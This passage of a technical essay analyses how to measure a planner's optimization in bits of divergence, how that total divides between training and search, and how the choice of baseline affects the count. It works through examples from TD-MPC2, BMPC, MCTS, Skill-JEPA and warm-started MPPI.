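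To measure regret, the evaluator must also execute the oracle's plans. In the normal example with $r = 0.4$, the planner picks the plan with the highest predicted value out of 9,000, so its regret is zero in predicted value but 2.3 standard deviations in realized value. Similarly, the fraction of attainable value would be 1 instead of 0.4 if the evaluator calculated it from predicted values.

Noisy realized values can bring back the optimizer's curse. Suppose an evaluator tests three possible oracles, all with a true success rate of 80%, on separate sets of 100 episodes. Each measured rate has a standard error of 4 points, so the highest of the three overstates the true rate by about 3.4 points on average. This inflates regret by the same amount and lowers the fraction. Retesting the chosen oracle on new episodes avoids this.

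## Planners that start from learned proposals or earlier plans

The formulas for bits so far treat the planner's starting distribution as "no optimization". That is reasonable for a search that starts from random actions, but deployed planners rarely start that way. The AntMaze planner in *CriticJEPA* can start from a trained network's suggestions, Gao and colleagues start CEM from a similar demonstration, and many controllers that replan start each search from the previous plan. In all these cases, some selection has happened before the search begins.

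### Dividing the bits between training and search

Let $P_0$ be the distribution of random plans and $Q$ the distribution of the planner's final plans. Let $P_1$ be the proposal distribution, meaning the plans that a trained component suggests before any search. With densities $p_0$, $q$ and $p_1$, the ratio $q/p_0$ equals $(q/p_1)(p_1/p_0)$. Taking logarithms and averaging over the final plans gives

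$$D(Q \,\|\, P_0) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q\left[\log_2 \frac{q}{p_1}\right]}_{\text{search}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q\left[\log_2 \frac{p_1}{p_0}\right]}_{\text{training}}$$

The search term is the divergence of the final plans from the proposals, so it is zero for a planner that executes a proposal chosen at random. The training term measures how much more likely training made the plans that the planner chose. It is negative if training made those plans less likely.

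Suppose random plans succeed once in 1,000 tries, learned proposals succeed half the time, and the only outcomes are success and failure. A planner that always succeeds then diverges from random plans by $\log_2 1{,}000 = 9.97$ bits. Search accounts for 1 bit of this, and training accounts for the other 8.97.

| Final success rate | Search bits | Training bits | Total bits | Fraction, random base | Fraction, proposal base |
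|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 8.97 | 9.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 7.97 | 8.50 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 50% (no search) | 0 | 3.98 | 3.98 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 20% (search misled by the model) | 0.28 | 0.99 | 1.27 | 0.20 | −0.60 |

The proposals are the same in every row, but the training term changes because it averages over the final plans. Each success counts as 8.97 bits in that average because it is 500 times as likely under the proposals as under random plans, while each failure counts as −1 bit because it is half as likely.

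In the last row, the search lowers the success rate from 50% to 20% but is still scored at 0.28 bits. The fraction of attainable value shows this damage only when the proposals are the base. With random plans as the base, the same planner scores 0.20. Regret doesn't depend on a base. Relative to a planner that always succeeds, it is 80 points.

### A policy inside the search

*A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) notes that MPPI usually starts from a wide Gaussian centred on zero, which covers the action space almost uniformly. TD-MPC2, a widely used system for controlling simulated robots, adds candidate plans from a policy network that it trains alongside the world model. It scores each plan by the predicted rewards plus a learned estimate of the rewards after the plan ends.

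The proposal distribution is then a mixture. If a share $w$ of the candidates comes from the policy, the mixture gives every plan at least $w$ times the policy's density. The search term is therefore at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits larger than if every candidate came from the policy. This bound is 4.3 bits when one candidate in 20 comes from the policy, and 1 bit when half do. The search can still find plans that the policy would never suggest.

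Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control*, measured what the search adds in TD-MPC2 by subtracting the average predicted value of the policy's proposals from the predicted value of the plan that MPPI selected. The gain stayed small on an easy walking-robot task but kept growing during training on a simulated humanoid and a simulated dog. At least some of the gain on those two harder tasks was real, because the planner also clearly outperformed the policy in actual episodes, but a gain in predicted value also includes optimism.

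BMPC trains its policy to imitate the planner by reducing the divergence of the planner's action distribution from the policy's. That divergence is the search term for a single action. By the end of training, the policy performs nearly as well as the planner, so almost all of the selection has moved into the training term. BMPC also learned faster than TD-MPC2. On the seven hardest locomotion tasks, it reached a target score in an average of 90,000 environment steps, compared with 360,000 for TD-MPC2.

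However, the imitating policy's better proposals didn't improve performance when Wang and colleagues used the policy only to guide TD-MPC2's search. Performance improved when they also used it to learn the value estimate. Moving bits of optimization from search to training doesn't by itself make the final plans better.

Other systems reuse earlier searches in a similar way. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) describes TD-M(PC)² as pulling its policy towards planner distributions stored from earlier steps. *GEM-MPC* (2026) first compares values to avoid imitating stored distributions that would make the policy worse.

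### Policy priors in tree search

AlphaZero, a program for chess, Go and shogi, and MuZero, which searches a learned model instead of known rules, also start from a policy network. Their planner is Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates one line of play at a time. In a given state, let $Q(a)$ be the estimated value of action $a$, $\pi(a)$ the policy's probability for it, and $\hat\pi(a)$ its share of the visits so far, with one extra visit counted for every action. After $N$ simulations, the search next tries the action with the highest

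$$Q(a) + \lambda_N \frac{\pi(a)}{\hat\pi(a)}, \qquad \lambda_N = \frac{c\sqrt N}{|A| + N}$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $c$ is a constant.

Visiting an action raises its share and lowers its score, so the search tends to even out the scores. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) points out what happens if they become exactly equal. Calling the common score $\alpha$ and solving for the visit shares gives

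$$\bar\pi(a) = \frac{\lambda_N\, \pi(a)}{\alpha - Q(a)}$$

Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that this is also the distribution $y$ that maximizes

$$\sum_a y(a)\,Q(a) - \lambda_N\, D(\pi \,\|\, y)$$

The proof is to differentiate with respect to $y(a)$ while keeping the probabilities summed to one, which gives $Q(a) + \lambda_N \pi(a)/y(a) = \alpha$, the condition for equal scores. Like MPPI, tree search therefore trades value against divergence, although its inventors designed the rule by hand. The policy $\pi$ comes first in this divergence, which is the same order as in Garrabrant's measure and the reverse of MPPI's.

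The coefficient $\lambda_N$ falls roughly as $1/\sqrt N$, so adding simulations has the same effect as lowering the temperature. For example, with $c = 1$, the policy might give 10% probability to an action worth 1 and 90% to an action worth 0.

| Simulations | $\lambda_N$ | Probability of the better action | Search bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 0.098 | 0.91 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.99 | 3.2 |

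After 10,000 simulations, the divergence from a coin flip between the two actions is only 0.9 bits. The training term is −2.3 bits because the policy favoured the worse action, and most of the search went into undoing that preference.

The visit shares only approximate $\bar\pi$. If $\bar\pi$ stayed fixed, the gap for any action would be at most $(|A|-1)/(|A|+N)$, which is 0.06 for two actions and 16 simulations. In a real search, $\bar\pi$ shifts as the value estimates change, so the gap can be larger.

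*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) uses the constant $c$ to adjust the search between following the policy and greedily choosing the action with the highest estimated value. If the policy imitates human players, the search term measures how far the search has moved from human play, which is easier to interpret than a distance from random moves.

### Better proposals with the same search

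A planner can also get better proposals by using a new action space. In *Skill-JEPA*, Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a network that compresses four consecutive actions into a short code, a "skill", and decodes it according to the current state. Training pushes the skills in the data towards a standard normal distribution, so the planner can draw random skills from that distribution and decode each one into actions that resemble the recorded behaviour in that state.

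The simplest planner they tested is random shooting with 9,000 samples. The results below are for LeWM with goals 80 steps away.

| Task | Best of 9,000, raw actions | Best of 9,000, skills | CEM, skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 44% | 94% | 69% |
| Reacher | 67% | 76% | 69% |
| Cube | 46% | 77% | 82% |
| Push-T | 9% | 22% | 33% |

With skills, choosing the best initial sample beats CEM on two tasks and comes close on Cube. The other two iterative planners tested didn't beat this method on any of the three tasks. Picking the best of 9,000 samples is still a lot of selection, about 11.7 bits of divergence from the planner's own starting distribution, with either raw actions or skills. The search term is therefore the same in the first two columns, and the improvement comes from what the planner samples and how well the model scores it.

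Couso Coddou and colleagues bound the second effect. Let $B$ be the largest possible prediction error, and let $D$ be the divergence, in nats, of the data's skill distribution in a given state from the planner's starting distribution. The average one-step error on the planner's first candidates is then at most the average error on the data's skills plus $B\sqrt{D/2}$. At 2 nats the added term reaches $B$, so the bound is no lower than the largest possible error. When they removed the part of the training loss that keeps $D$ small, the gains disappeared. Starting CEM from a Gaussian with the mean and variance of the skills learned without it didn't restore the gains, because skills that look normally distributed over the whole dataset can still occupy a small region in each state.

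The bound applies only to the first candidates. CEM's later samples can drift away from the data again, which could explain why 30 iterations of refinement did worse on Two-Room than no refinement.

The training term is infinite here if an evaluator calculates it over action sequences. On Push-T, a skill has four numbers and decodes into four actions, which have eight numbers in total. The decoded plans therefore occupy a lower-dimensional subset of the plan space, and random actions have zero probability of landing in it. An evaluator has to compare outcomes instead.

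### Planning without search

Nguyen and colleagues replaced the search with a network of about 1.5 million parameters. They trained it on the recorded episodes to output the next action from the current latent state, the goal and the number of steps left. The robot executes the network's output directly, so $Q = P_1$ and the search term is zero.

| Task | Network, no search | Best search-based planner |
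|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 100% | 87.5% |
| Push-T | 84.2% | 82.5% |
| Cube | 98.7% | 70.5% |
| Reacher | 99.7% | 70.3% |

The planners in the last column include CEM, MPPI, gradient descent and iCEM, a variant of CEM with smoother noise. CEM took 100 to 130 times as long per decision as the network. The result for Push-T is the weakest. CEM was ahead there in a smaller set of test episodes, 89.3% to 84.7%, and reached 90% with the best of twelve settings.

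Part of the network's lead may come from more frequent feedback. The network receives a new image after every action, or 50 times in an episode, while CEM executes 25 actions before replanning. Replanning with CEM after every action would test this, but it would take 25 times as much computation.

On Push-T, the network's success rate rose with the amount of training data, from 40.5% with 1% of the episodes to 67% with 10% and 85% with all of them. Run-time search was zero bits in all three cases. If random plans succeed about once in 900, as in Zhang and Li's Push-T tests, the fully trained network's outcomes diverge from those of random plans by roughly 7.7 bits.

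*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) introduces RP1, a planner that uses a trained network to carry out its search. RP1 starts from a plan of zeros. It rolls the plan out, calculates its predicted value and gradient, and passes these to the network, which changes the plan. On Two-Room with goals 100 steps away, RP1 used nine rollouts and succeeded 99.3% of the time. CEM used 9,000 rollouts and succeeded 73% of the time with the same learned value function, and 13% when it used latent distance instead.

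The best of nine random plans would average only 4.1 rank bits, so the number of rollouts doesn't show how selective RP1 is. The identity also doesn't determine how much credit belongs to training and how much to search. If a plan of zeros counts as the proposal, nearly all the selection appears as search, because such a plan rarely reaches a distant goal. But nine rollouts are enough only because training shaped how RP1 uses them. An evaluator could estimate training's contribution by giving ordinary gradient descent the same nine rollouts.

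### Overruling the policy

When the policy is already good, a search is worth running only if it improves on the policy. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Second Thoughts*, test for this before executing a plan. After MPPI finds a plan, their system runs that plan and the policy's own action sequence four times each in a world model with random transitions. It executes the plan's first action only if the plan's average return exceeds the policy's by more than twice the standard deviation of the policy's four returns. Otherwise it executes the policy's action.

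The fresh rollouts matter because the search has already favoured plans that scored well by chance. They can't correct an error that recurs in every rollout, so a plan the model consistently overrates can still pass. The test also saves no computation, since the search runs either way.

Tran and Yu took 9,000 decisions from partly trained systems and executed both the searched action and the policy's action from the same simulator state. The searched action led to a higher return in about 33% of cases. This rose only to 42% among the tenth of plans with the largest predicted margin over the policy, so even a large predicted advantage usually did not lead to an improvement. The rule accepted 47% of plans.

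They also ran longer continuations from 1,800 states. The policy alone succeeded from 746 of them.

| | Failures repaired | Successes lost | Fraction, policy as base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the search | 25 | 31 | −0.006 |
| Follow it only if it passes the test | 44 | 13 | 0.029 |

A planner that always follows the search diverges from the policy at every step and performs slightly worse than the policy alone. If the planner uses the test to decide when to follow the search, searching helps, but it closes only 3% of the gap between the policy and an oracle that always succeeds.

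The system searches only while it collects training data, and the finished policy acts without searching. On three precise manipulation tasks, policies trained with the test succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 32% for policies trained on unfiltered plans.

### Bits per plan and bits per episode

Adding up the bits from successive rounds of replanning can overstate how much a planner has optimized. Suppose a robot has four possible moves at each step, plans five moves ahead, executes the first and plans again. Picking one plan out of 1,024 equally likely ones is worth 10 bits, so the sum over five rounds is 50 bits. The robot has made only five moves in those rounds, and picking those is worth 10 bits. The sum is too large because each round also chooses four moves that the robot doesn't execute, and later rounds choose them again.

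An evaluator can avoid this by counting only the actions that the robot executes. Write $h_t$ for everything that has happened before step $t$. If the base also specifies how a random controller would act in each situation, then

$$D_{\text{episode}} = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_Q\left[ D\big(q(a_t \mid h_t) \,\|\, p_0(a_t \mid h_t)\big) \right]$$

The environment responds to a given action in the same way under both controllers, so the environment's probabilities cancel. In the example, each move contributes 2 bits. If a planner executes each plan in full, plans from different rounds don't overlap, so their divergences can be added. For random shooting with 9,000 plans, run twice in an episode, the total is 23.4 bits.

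Rank bits for success don't add up in this way, because a random controller also gets more chances. In Zhang and Li's PointMaze tests, 9.7% of random plans reached the goal, so a success counts as 3.4 bits. If a second random plan had the same chance, 18.5% of two-plan episodes would succeed, and a success would count as 2.4 bits. Adding 3.4 bits for each plan would give nearly 7 bits.

### Carrying the last plan forward

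Starting each search from the previous plan, usually called a warm start, changes the planner's starting distribution every round. Under some published definitions, this also changes the base, the distribution from which divergence is measured. Williams and colleagues usually measure divergence from a controller that commands nothing, but *ProxPI* (Im, Lim and Lee, 2026) defines MPPI's base as the distribution around the current plan. Divergences measured under the two definitions aren't comparable.

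Im and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which the problem stays the same between rounds and the cost is bowl-shaped. Each MPPI update then closes a fixed fraction of the distance to the best plan. Suppose a plan is a single number, the search starts at 0, the best plan is 4, and each update halves the remaining distance. With a sampling spread of 1, moving the centre by $\Delta$ gives a divergence of $\Delta^2/2$ nats.

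| Round | Plan | Bits from the previous plan | Bits from the original base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.89 | 2.89 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.72 | 6.49 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.18 | 8.84 |
| Sum | | 3.79 | 18.22 |

After three rounds the plan is 8.84 bits from the original base. Adding up the last column gives too much, because later rounds inherit the first round's selection and so it is counted three times. Adding up the bits from each previous plan gives too little here, but it can also give too much. If the plan moved to 2 and then back to 0, this sum would be 5.8 bits even though the plan ended where it began. The mismatch arises because the identity's terms add up to the total only if they are all averaged over the final plans.

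Restarting from a policy's proposal in every round causes a different measurement error. If the policy always proposes 0, each update moves the plan to 2, and the next round discards that progress. The search term stays at 2.89 bits per round, while it keeps falling for the planner that carries its plan forward. Comparing bits per round therefore makes the stuck planner appear to search harder.

Im and colleagues found the same failure on simulated robots. Their planners used the simulator's own dynamics, so errors in a learned model didn't cause it. On five tasks that didn't suit the policy, such as asking a walking robot to squat, restarting from the policy's proposal made essentially no progress, even with more samples. MPPI without the policy scored between 0.76 and 1.00 on a scale where 1 means that the robot reached and held its target. Drawing half of the samples around the last plan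 and half around the policy's proposal scored between 0.89 and 0.98. Their method, which samples around the last plan and penalises straying from the policy, scored between 0.90 and 0.99.

### Which base for which question

To find out whether a planner's search is worth its running time, an evaluator should use the proposals as the baseline, because the robot would execute them without the search. These proposals are the policy's actions in TD-MPC2 and the previous plan in a warm-started controller.

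Measuring from random actions suits questions about the whole system, including comparisons between systems with different proposals. If each system is instead measured from its own proposals, Nguyen and colleagues' network scores zero bits and CEM scores many, even though the network reaches more goals on most tasks.

The choice of base matters most to anyone who wants to limit how hard a system optimizes. Suppose a rule requires each search to pick at random from the best quarter of its proposals, which is 2 bits of optimization, and the developers then train the policy to reproduce the result exactly. The next search starts from the improved policy and can keep the best quarter again. After ten cycles, the system draws from roughly the best millionth of the original plans, which is 20 bits, although no single search has exceeded the limit. Developers can measure this total only against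 a base that stays fixed across the cycles.
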